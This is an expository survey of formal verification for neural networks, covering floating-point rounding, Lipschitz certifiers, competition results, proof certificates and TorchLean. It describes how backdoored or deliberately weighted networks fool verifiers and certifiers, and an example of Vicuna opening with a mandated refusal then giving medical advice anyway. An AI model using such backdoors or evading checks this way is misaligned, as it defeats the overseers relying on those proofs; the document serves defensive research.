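The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the bounds worsen quickly because each part is bounded separately using its own worst-case input, as in interval propagation. The correction in the table moves the average effect of one part into the other before bounding them, which doubles the accuracy proved.

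The main obstacle was the error left over from approximation. The table that determines attention is almost entirely one simple pattern, over 600 times stronger than the next strongest. But this table is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One alternative they suggest is to estimate the typical effect of the errors, but that would give up the guarantee.

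*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two follow-ups, by Wu and co-authors in 2024 and Jaburi and co-authors in 2025, and recommends the method for grading explanations. An explanation gives a tighter bound if it is faithful and a shorter proof if it is simple. Grading explanations may be the method's most practical use for now. The toy models lack GPT-2's multilayer perceptrons and normalisation steps, and nobody has explained GPT-2 completely enough to support a proof of this kind.

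The task was also chosen to be trivial to specify. "The largest of four numbers" and the distribution of inputs both have exact definitions, but in a conversation there is no exact definition of a correct reply or of the distribution of messages.

### From the next token to "harmless"

It is easy to write a postcondition requiring the top-ranked token to stay first. Its score must exceed 50,256 others, and each comparison is a linear inequality. There is no way to write the requirement that an answer be harmless in this form.

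Length is part of the difficulty, because an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 predictions, and each depends on the tokens before it. If the model always chose its top-ranked token, one could certify the predictions one after another. But chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens, so the precondition for the last prediction would have to cover everything the model might have written by then. With only two likely tokens at each step, that is about 10⁹⁰ possible texts.

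Even a proof about whole answers would need a definition of harm. A specification could instead require that the answer to a dangerous question open with a refusal, but this would constrain only the first few tokens, so a harmful answer could still satisfy it. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to answer every medical question with only a fixed sentence saying that it wasn't authorised to give medical advice. Several of its answers would have satisfied the specification because they began with that sentence, but they then gave explicit medical advice.

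One could use a second network to define harm but, as with the stop-sign detector, the proof would show only that the two networks agree. The second network learns its definition from examples people have labelled. Whether the same chemical instructions are harmful may also depend on who is asking and why, which may not be clear from the text.

Some requirements on text, such as never printing a particular password, have exact definitions. These rarely need a proof about the network, because a few lines of ordinary code can check each answer before the user sees it.

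## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

Nearly all the proofs described so far concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. The program that classifies digits or steers an aircraft uses floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of most operations. Because of this rounding, a theorem that is true of the real-number network can be false of the program.

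The standard format for neural networks, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A network with a single ReLU is enough to turn this into a false theorem:

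y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

Over the real numbers, y = x for every positive x. The specification "if x is between 1 and 2, then y is at least 1" is therefore true, and interval propagation proves it. But in float32, the network returns 0 for every x in that range.

Training is very unlikely to produce such weights, and in an ordinary network the rounding errors are tiny compared with the scores. Whether these errors can invalidate a proof depends on how much margin the proof leaves and on who chose the weights.

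### What the computer actually does

Predicting the rounding requires knowing every operation the program performs, and in what order. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a standard exchange format that lists the layers but not the order of the additions inside them. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this order can vary because a processor may split a sum into parts and compute them in parallel. The software may also merge neighbouring layers to save time, or choose between several algorithms for the same layer while the network runs.

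Software can compute a convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, in several ways, including a plain loop, a matrix multiplication and two faster methods that rearrange the arithmetic. Each method rounds differently. PyTorch and Keras, two popular libraries, let users fix which method is used, but ONNX Runtime, which runs ONNX files, does not.

Exporting a network to ONNX can also introduce errors. Developers do the conversion largely by hand, without proving that the new version computes the same function, and no tool translates the ONNX file back into the original program. The format's documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a formula. A verifier might therefore prove something about the exported file that is false for the original program, even if both used exact arithmetic.

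### Proofs with no slack

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to use rounding to refute a verifier's proofs systematically. They chose a complete verifier, MIPVerify. A complete verifier also settles the very close cases, in which a tiny rounding error is enough to change the answer. Their method finds such cases on purpose:

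1. Take a test image for which MIPVerify proves robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Repeatedly alter that image by random amounts of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until the running network gives a different answer.

They tried this on 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five implementations of convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes. The perturbations were of ordinary size, up to 0.1 per pixel for MNIST.

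CROWN, whose bounds are looser, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened MNIST images, so this attack gave it no false proofs. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also designed their own networks in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). Each contains a backdoor, so a trigger input changes the network's answer even though a complete verifier finds the network robust.

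### A certifier with verified code

Rounding and ordinary bugs can also make the verifier's own calculations wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier designed to rule out both. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. The certifier uses Lipschitz certification and computes, once per network, a separate constant L for the gap between each pair of scores. An image passes if its best score exceeds every other score by more than L × ε for that pair.

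All the calculations use exact fractions. Where the certifier shortens a fraction to save time, it adds the resulting error to the bound.

Verified code was needed because an earlier certifier, by Klas Leino and co-authors, could wrongly certify images as robust. It computed L with a method that approaches the true value from below, and a bug made the result far too small for some networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes the network's outputs. The earlier certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

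Their own method approaches L from above. The square root of the sum of a weight table's squared entries is never less than the layer's Lipschitz constant, but it can be much too large. To shrink the overestimate, the certifier repeatedly multiplies the table by its transpose, which squares the constant each time. It then bounds the result and takes one square root for each multiplication. For the first layer of the earlier two-ReLU example, whose constant is √2 or about 1.414, the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48.

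With 11 rounds, the certifier proved robustness at a distance of 0.3 for 95.74% of MNIST's test images, 0.02 percentage points below the unverified certifier's figure for the same network. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10.

The Dafny proof covers the certifier's code, but its definition of the network uses real numbers. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

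### Counterexamples to its certificates

A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how sensitive a network is, so its certificates have some slack even in close cases. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that this slack isn't always enough to cover the rounding. A counterexample is a pair of inputs at most ε apart that the float32 network classifies differently, although the certifier has certified the first at distance ε.

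To find counterexamples, Murray started from a test image, moved it across the decision boundary with a standard attack, and then searched along the line between the two images for the point where the network's answer changes. The search stopped after 30 counterexamples for each of Tobler and colleagues' three networks, which classify MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Murray confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic.

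The distances were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and they depend on the precision of the number format. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, they ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. In float64, which keeps 53, they ranged from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

These pairs prove that the certificates are unsound for float32, but a perturbation of a millionth is too small to matter to users. Murray therefore also attacked the certified test images at the standard distances (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), considering only ordinary 8-bit images, and found no counterexample on any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but the result is plausible because most certificates had slack far larger than any error float32 rounding could introduce.

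The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights, as someone who publishes a network online could. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it with biases in the output layer. Over the real numbers, this leaves the network almost unchanged. In float32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the sums in the output layer pick up large rounding errors that remain after the biases cancel. The errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

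Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary image within that distance that the network classifies differently. With biases of three and four million, the same search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts are minimums because the search can miss counterexamples.

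Tobler and colleagues' formal specification covers only networks without biases, so strictly speaking their theorem doesn't apply to the altered networks. This restriction doesn't explain the faulty certificates, though, because the argument over real numbers also holds for networks with biases, and the three original networks have none.

### Why a larger Lipschitz constant doesn't help

Increasing L is a poor way to account for rounding, because L × ε shrinks towards zero as the inputs get closer together, whereas rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between neighbouring inputs. In the one-ReLU network, x = 4 gives 0, and the next float32 number, which is less than a millionth larger, gives 8.

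Float32 has finitely many numbers, so some constant is large enough to cover every jump. Covering this jump would take a constant of about 17 million, and at ε = 0.3 the check would then require a gap of five million between the scores.

Jia and Rinard warn that another possible repair, verifying a slightly larger ε than one claims (such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999), guarantees nothing. In Murray's experiment, the altered networks had the same Lipschitz constants as the originals but rounding errors about a million times larger. The margin needed therefore depends on the network, and choosing it requires a bound on that network's rounding error.

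### Bounding the rounding error

Murray's repaired check adds two terms for rounding:

m(x) > L × ε + E₀ + E₁

Here m(x) is the gap between the best score and another score when the float32 network runs on x. E₀ limits how far rounding can move that gap at x itself, and E₁ limits how far it can move it at any input within ε of x. The proof compares the float32 network with the real-number one twice:

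1. Over the real numbers, the gap at x is at least m(x) − E₀.
2. At any x′ within ε of x, the real-number gap is at least m(x) − E₀ − L × ε.
3. When the float32 network runs on x′, the gap is at least m(x) − E₀ − L × ε − E₁. The check makes this positive, so the answer stays the same.

The certifier computes E₀ and E₁ one layer at a time. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by roughly its Lipschitz constant. It also adds new error, which grows with the number and size of the terms in its sums. Large cancelling biases therefore raise E₀ and E₁, although they leave L unchanged. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value float32 can store.

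In the one-ReLU network, rounding can change y by up to 4. To guarantee y ≥ 1 in float32, this kind of proof would have to show that y ≥ 5 over the real numbers, so it correctly fails for x between 1 and 2.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. On the networks with large biases it certified nothing at the standard distances. On ordinary networks, the cost in certified accuracy is usually small:

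| Data | ε | Real-number check | With the rounding terms | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

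The last column uses a second run of the network in float64, whose rounding error is negligible. The certifier uses this run to measure how far the float32 calculation has drifted at x and how large the numbers inside the network are. It can then replace some of its worst-case assumptions with these measurements.

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy in the basic version, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one point. The difference comes from the inputs rather than the size of the network. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the permitted perturbation, compared with 35 times for an EMNIST image. The method certifies nothing in float16.

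Some older verifiers also account for float32 rounding, but often lose much more certified accuracy by doing so. ERAN's float32 mode, which uses a somewhat smaller region around each image, has a certified accuracy of 0.02% on the same CIFAR-10 network, compared with 41.26% over the real numbers.

Murray proved the floating-point theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that has not yet been verified. Tobler and colleagues had verified code, but for a theorem about real numbers.

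### The same network on another machine

Murray's theorem assumes standard floating-point rules, which common software doesn't always follow. TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a simpler program that follows the standard. Murray also derives larger error terms that would cover TensorFlow's behavior, though not in Rocq. The theory doesn't cover merged layers, hardware-specific algorithms or low-precision chips.

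An attacker can exploit such differences. Murray cites 2025 work by Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, who built networks with a backdoor triggered by a particular computing environment, such as a certain precision or order of summation. For example, adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 gives 0 in one order and 1 in another, and later layers could use that difference to switch the network's answer. Testing such a network on one machine may therefore not reveal how it will behave on another.

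Integer arithmetic avoids part of the problem, since integer sums are the same in any order unless a number grows too large to store. Many deployed networks use 8-bit integers to save time and memory. But verifiers built for real numbers don't apply directly to these quantized networks.

### What counts as a counterexample?

Rounding can also invalidate the counterexamples a verifier finds. An input that violates the property in real arithmetic may satisfy it when the network runs, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that this has happened on some of the annual competition's benchmarks.

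Earlier rounds of the competition allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the inputs allows counterexamples from outside the region the property covers. In the two-ReLU example, y is at least 0.8 whenever both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The input (0.39999, 0.4) gives 0.79999, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 it would count as a counterexample even though the property is true. One tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

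Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule that the organisers introduced in 2026. The input must now satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output:

- If the output violates the postcondition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the output violates it only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

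Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is a floating-point calculation. In very close cases, a different software version or processor might change the verdict, so the rule makes the results repeatable but still dependent on the software.

The rule also applies only to counterexamples. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and several other entrants assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. If one of them proves a property that is false of the network as ONNX Runtime executes it, the tool earns its 10 points unless another entrant finds an input that violates the property exactly.

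## What would verified code for a learned model have to guarantee?

Rounding is only one reason a valid proof can fail to protect the people who rely on a model. A developer writes training code, runs it to produce a network, exports the network to another format and passes the file to a verifier. In the finished product, other programs turn sensor readings into the network's inputs and its outputs into actions. A mistake at any of these steps can make the product unsafe, even if the verifier's proof about the file is correct.

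A guarantee for the whole product needs a chain of six claims:

| Claim | Current status |
|---|---|
| The training code computes the right gradients | Proved over the real numbers for some programs, tested for the large libraries |
| The exported network computes the same function as the original | Usually assumed, sometimes tested |
| The verifier is sound | Mostly tested, proved for a few certifiers and proof checkers |
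| The network has the property that the verifier checks | Proved, one network at a time |
| That property implies the one wanted for real-world objects | Proved where the objects have exact definitions, assumed for photographs and free text |
| The surrounding system is then safe | Proved for simplified models of the physics |

No existing tool covers the whole chain. Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight tools on five features, including a precise meaning for every specification and certificates that others can check. No tool had all five, and the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, had none of them.

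### Three lemmas for a braking car

Cordeiro and colleagues write the last three claims as lemmas. They consider an ordinary program s that uses a trained network f in place of a function nobody knows how to write. An encoding e turns real-world objects into the numbers f accepts, and a decoding u turns f's output into something s can use. The composition u ∘ f ∘ e runs e first, then f, then u.

1. **Ξ(f).** The network has the property Ξ, which concerns only lists of numbers.
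2. **For all g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).** Any network with Ξ, once it has its encoding and decoding, has the property Φ, which concerns real-world objects.
3. **For all h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)).** Any component with Φ gives the whole program the property Ψ.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, applies the lemmas to a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. If the following car closes the gap at speed v and brakes at a rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to stop closing. At 20 metres per second, with B = 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The three properties are then:

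- Ψ: if the gap starts out larger than v²/2B, the cars never collide.
- Φ: whenever the gap is larger than v²/2B, the controller brakes at a rate of at least B.
- Ξ: the same as Φ, but stated in the scaled numbers between −1 and 1 that the network receives.

A scaling error would show up in the second lemma. Suppose the encoding maps gaps of 0 to 200 metres onto the range from −1 to 1, and a software update changes this to 0 to 400 metres. A gap of 50 metres used to become −0.5 and now becomes −0.75, which in Ξ stands for 25 metres. At 20 metres per second that is less than the 40 metres needed, so Ξ no longer requires the network to brake. The car may then hit the one in front, even though the network hasn't changed and the verifier's proof of Ξ is still valid.

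The second and third lemmas hold for every network with the required property, so a company that retrains its network has to prove only the first lemma again.

The lemmas also need different tools. A verifier such as Marabou can prove the first, while proof assistants are better suited to the other two. The specification language Vehicle can translate one specification for both Marabou and the proof assistant Agda. Komendantskaya notes that these were the only two tools it connected to in 2025. Reasoning about a moving car requires a prover that handles differential equations, such as KeYmaera X.

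For a camera or a chatbot, the second lemma usually cannot be proved, because nobody can define "a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and the embedding gap separates sentences from vectors. The third lemma depends on its model of the world. The theorem assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies if that car brakes.

### Correct gradients do not make a correct model

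Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, which is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each weight. Software libraries compute the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's operations.

When a program works backwards through y = x² + 3x at x = 2, the square contributes 2x = 4 and the multiplication contributes 3. Both operations use x, so the program has to add their contributions to get the gradient, 7. If a bug overwrote the first contribution instead of adding to it, the program would return 3 or 4. Training would still run and the loss might still fall, so the bug could go unnoticed for a long time.

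In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used Lean to rule out bugs of this kind. Their system, Certigrad, trains models that involve random sampling, and they proved that its gradients are correct on average.

TorchLean, a newer framework, lets people write, train and verify networks inside Lean. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, prove that for every supported graph of operations G,

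backprop(G, x, ȳ) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ ȳ

Here ⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph computes, D⟦G⟧(x) is the table of its derivatives at x, ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns, and ȳ holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each output. The theorem requires a correct derivative rule for each operation. The proof then covers any graph built from those operations, so someone who adds a new operation only has to prove that its derivative rule is correct.

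The theorem is about real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding. It also requires the derivatives to exist, and ReLU has none at zero. Software normally treats the slope there as 0, which can give a wrong derivative. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation with this convention returns 0 at x = 0. For operations like ReLU, George and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with extra conditions that exclude the points where the derivative doesn't exist.

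Exact gradients don't guarantee a correct network, because they depend on the loss and data the programmer chose. If a tenth of the 7s in the training set are labelled 1, exact gradients will push the network towards classifying 7s as 1s. In the earlier example with two training points, every gradient was exact, yet training never changed the weight w₂, and moving an input by slightly more than 0.2 was enough to make the classifier mislabel it. The result also depends on the machine. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%.

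Conversely, a proof that a trained network has the required property is valid even if the training code had bugs, because the verifier treats the weights as fixed numbers regardless of how they were produced. The later claims in the chain therefore don't strictly require verified gradients, although verifying them removes a source of bugs that are hard to find.

They matter more when the property itself contains a derivative. One way to prove that a controller is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls as the system moves. Checking that it falls requires its gradient, which George and colleagues compute with their verified backpropagation.

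### One graph, several kinds of number

Some tools that export networks from PyTorch record the operations in one run. If a network's code treats dark pictures differently from bright ones, and the developer exports it with a bright picture, the exported file may contain only the steps for bright pictures.

A network written in TorchLean needs no export, because training, running and verification all use the same graph. What changes is the kind of number that passes through it:

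| Numbers | Purpose | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems, including the one about gradients | Lean's core |
| Intervals and linear bounds | Verifying a whole region of inputs | Lean's core, where the bounding rules have proofs |
| Real numbers, rounded after every operation | Theorems about rounding error | Lean's core |
| 32-bit floating point, defined bit by bit in Lean | Running a network with known rounding | That the deployed hardware rounds in the same way |
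| The computer's own floating point | Fast running | Code that Lean's core can't examine |
| GPU arithmetic | Large networks | The GPU code and the hardware |

For example, when evaluated with real numbers, the graph of the two-ReLU network from the discussion of verifiers turns the input (0.5, 0.5) into 1. When evaluated with intervals, the same graph turns the box where each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 into the range from 0.6 to 1.2. If the interval rule for each operation encloses every possible result of that operation, we can prove that the final range encloses every possible output by going through the graph one operation at a time.

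George and colleagues also prove that, for the basic operations, bit-level floating-point arithmetic gives the same results as rounded real arithmetic, as long as no result overflows or becomes undefined.

Precise definitions can expose ordinary bugs too. To turn scores into probabilities, many programs compute log(eᵃ + eᵇ). For a = 100 and b = 99, the answer is about 100.3, but e¹⁰⁰ is too large for 32-bit floating point, so a naive program returns infinity. Subtracting the larger score from both scores first and adding it back at the end avoids this. The two programs compute the same function over the real numbers, so only a definition that includes overflow can distinguish them.

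Matching table sizes can hide similar errors. Suppose a program should add a separate constant for each of ten classes to the scores for a batch of ten images. If it adds one constant per image instead, the sizes still match and PyTorch raises no error. In TorchLean, the shape is part of the table's type, and the programmer has to specify how to repeat a short list across a larger table.

The proofs do not cover GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. TorchLean pairs each kernel with the operation it is supposed to carry out and explicitly assumes that the two agree. This assumption has conditions on such things as the number format, the memory layout and the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Tests can support the assumption but don't prove it.

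This is a large exception, since nobody trains a large model without such hardware. Stating the assumption is still better than the usual practice of leaving it unwritten, which prevents anyone from telling which results depend on it.

### What TorchLean has checked so far

The first experiment used a linear classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images of digits. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean's checker certified 318 of them as robust to a change of up to 0.02 in any input value. A linear classifier is the easiest case because a simple formula gives the exact answer. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights.

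A small network for MNIST digits was much harder. George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 robustness properties:

| Method | Where it ran | Properties established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with tuned bounds | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | outside program, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | outside program, GPU | 13 | 7.67 s |

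The outside program's 13 results don't count as TorchLean proofs until Lean has replayed the bounds they rely on. TorchLean doesn't yet have its own branch and bound, and rebuilding all of α,β-CROWN in Lean is still in progress.

Even the six results from Lean depend on more than its core, because the bounds are computed in the computer's own floating point, and a Python script first converts the network from an ONNX file. Rounding and export are two of the gaps the framework is meant to close, but these results still rely on assumptions about both.

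In the controller experiment, exact control over rounding made computation far slower. One stage searches for states in which a proposed controller breaks its stability conditions. This took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with the bit-by-bit version of floating point, roughly 80,000 times as long. At that rate, an hour of ordinary training would take about nine years. Presumably most of the extra time goes into simulating each arithmetic operation. For all but tiny networks, the realistic plan is to train in ordinary software and use Lean only to check the result.

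### How often are verifiers wrong?

The annual competition gives a rough idea of how often verification tools are wrong. For the main track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Five of the 13 tools had none.

These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples, so not every wrong answer is a false proof. Most of Agate's wrong answers were probably correct verdicts with invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. This fits the results on the chatbot filters, where the best tools found counterexamples to 662 properties and Agate received 661 penalties.

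The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum don't show how many of their errors were false proofs. Almost all of the errors came from the same tiny chatbot filters, so verifiers can make mistakes even on small networks. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

The competition can also miss false proofs, because it penalises one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find, and reports that a property holds if those outputs stay within the limits. This doesn't prove the property, and SobolBox's developer openly describes such answers as unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs, had only two wrong answers and earned full marks on two benchmarks.

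Vibecheck, the largely AI-written tool that came second, gave no wrong answers, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. The most informative evidence comes from benchmarks whose designers know the right answers in advance. On SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and claimed 14 proofs without a penalty. α,β-CROWN's wrong answer came from that benchmark. Vibecheck also got all 100 of the encoded logical formulas right. These are good test results, but Vibecheck could still have an error that appears only on some other kind of network.

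### Certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no single run can confirm a proof.

One solution is to verify the verifier, as Tobler and colleagues did with their Lipschitz certifier. Komendantskaya considers this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a large program that runs on several platforms. Alternatively, the verifier can output its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program checks. This resembles proof-carrying code, a term George Necula introduced in the 1990s for software that comes with a proof of its own safety.

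Marabou's certificates rely on the Farkas lemma. The lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, and those numbers are the certificate.

The two-ReLU network makes a good example. The specification was that y ≥ 0.75 when both inputs are at least 0.4 and at most 0.6. A counterexample would need y < 0.75, and there are two cases:

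- **x₁ ≥ x₂.** Here y = 2x₂, so a counterexample needs 2x₂ < 0.75. The box requires x₂ ≥ 0.4. Multiplying this by 2 gives 2x₂ ≥ 0.8, and together the two inequalities give 0.8 < 0.75.
- **x₁ ≤ x₂.** Here y = x₁ + x₂, so a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ < 0.75. Adding x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.4 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8, and again 0.8 < 0.75.

The certificate consists of the split into two cases and the multipliers for each. Finding a good split and the right multipliers can take a verifier hours. A program can check them using only multiplication, addition and a test that no case is missing.

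Omri Isac and co-authors first built such a checker for Marabou in C++. It used floating-point arithmetic and had no proof of correctness, so users still had to trust it. Remi Desmartin and co-authors then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run programs, and proved it correct. Komendantskaya describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

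Even a verified checker confirms only what Marabou proved about the real-number network, not how the float32 network behaves.

Certificates are more useful if several verifiers can share one format. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer proposed such a format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. It records the tree of choices about which ReLUs are on or off, because most complete verifiers build such a tree, whatever method they use to bound each branch. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, whose 94 wrong answers show why checking is worthwhile.

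TorchLean has its own checker for certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN. An outside program supplies the bounds for every operation in the network, and Lean recalculates them from the graph and rejects the certificate if they don't match. Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require a proof with every claim that a property holds. This requirement would immediately expose tools such as SobolBox.

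### Checking the rules instead of the answers

A certificate has to accompany every answer. One can also check a verifier's mathematical rules once and for all, as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) does with a tool called ProveSound.

One such rule gives the straight line above an unstable ReLU. If the input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the rule is

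ReLU(b) ≤ u × (b − l) / (u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, this gives the line 0.5b + 0.1 used earlier for the two-ReLU network. A sign error that turned it into 0.5b − 0.1 would make the verifier unsound, because at b = 0.2 the line would equal 0 while the ReLU equals 0.2. ProveSound uses a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic formulas to check for such errors for all values of l, u and b at once.

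A verifier must be sound for every network, which is hard to guarantee because networks can have any size and structure. However, a rule for one operation depends only on a neuron, its inputs and the other neurons that appear in their bounds. Singh and colleagues therefore use one small symbolic network to represent every possible set of these neurons. A rule that is sound for this small network is sound for any network, with any number of layers.

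ProveSound checks rules written in a special language, ConstraintFlow, but not the large libraries that implement the same rules in practice. A programmer who copies a proved rule incorrectly will still get an unsound verifier, so certificates remain necessary for the software people use.

### Machine-checked bounds on future errors

For many tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, nobody can write down the property that a verifier should check. Learning theory offers a weaker guarantee, a limit on how often a network will be wrong on new data.

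A simple version covers a finite collection H of possible networks. If the n training examples are independent random draws from the same distribution as the future inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in H satisfies

future error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here |H| is the number of networks in the collection. For a network design with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, |H| is 256¹⁰⁰⁰. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.22, so a network that makes no training errors will be wrong on at most 22% of future inputs. With 100,000 weights, the square root is about 2.2, which doesn't limit the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

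The bound holds for every network in H, including whichever one the training code returns, so it doesn't depend on correct gradients either. Testing on fresh data is often more informative. With 10,000 fresh examples, the margin is about 0.012, regardless of how many weights the network has.

Researchers have checked such bounds by machine for several years. In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart proved bounds for learned models in Rocq. In 2025, Sho Sonoda and co-authors formalised a more refined bound in Lean. This bound replaces the number of networks with their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in a collection can fit random labels. If they can fit any random labels perfectly, as many large networks can, this bound is useless too. In 2026, Yuanhe Zhang, Jason Lee and Fanghui Liu formalised more of the theory behind such results in Lean.

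Formalising these theorems removes the risk of a mistake in the mathematics. It can't establish their main assumption, which is that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Suppose 2% of the training pictures show a road at night, and the network is wrong on half of those and right on all the others. Its error rate is then 1%. If the owner moves the camera to a place where 40% of the pictures are taken at night, the error rate rises to 20%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply there because the distribution has changed.

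## Does AI that writes proofs remove the obstacle?

Many claims in the chain from training code to finished product have no proof because proofs about software used to take experts months or years. In 2026, language models made such proofs far less work to write. This helps wherever somebody can state exactly what to prove, but perception and language models usually lack such a statement.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

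In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude, Anthropic's language model, prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs, which once took years of expert effort, are now practical for real projects.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test calls the library through a small piece of code, its entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this statement for 239 entry points:

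for every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

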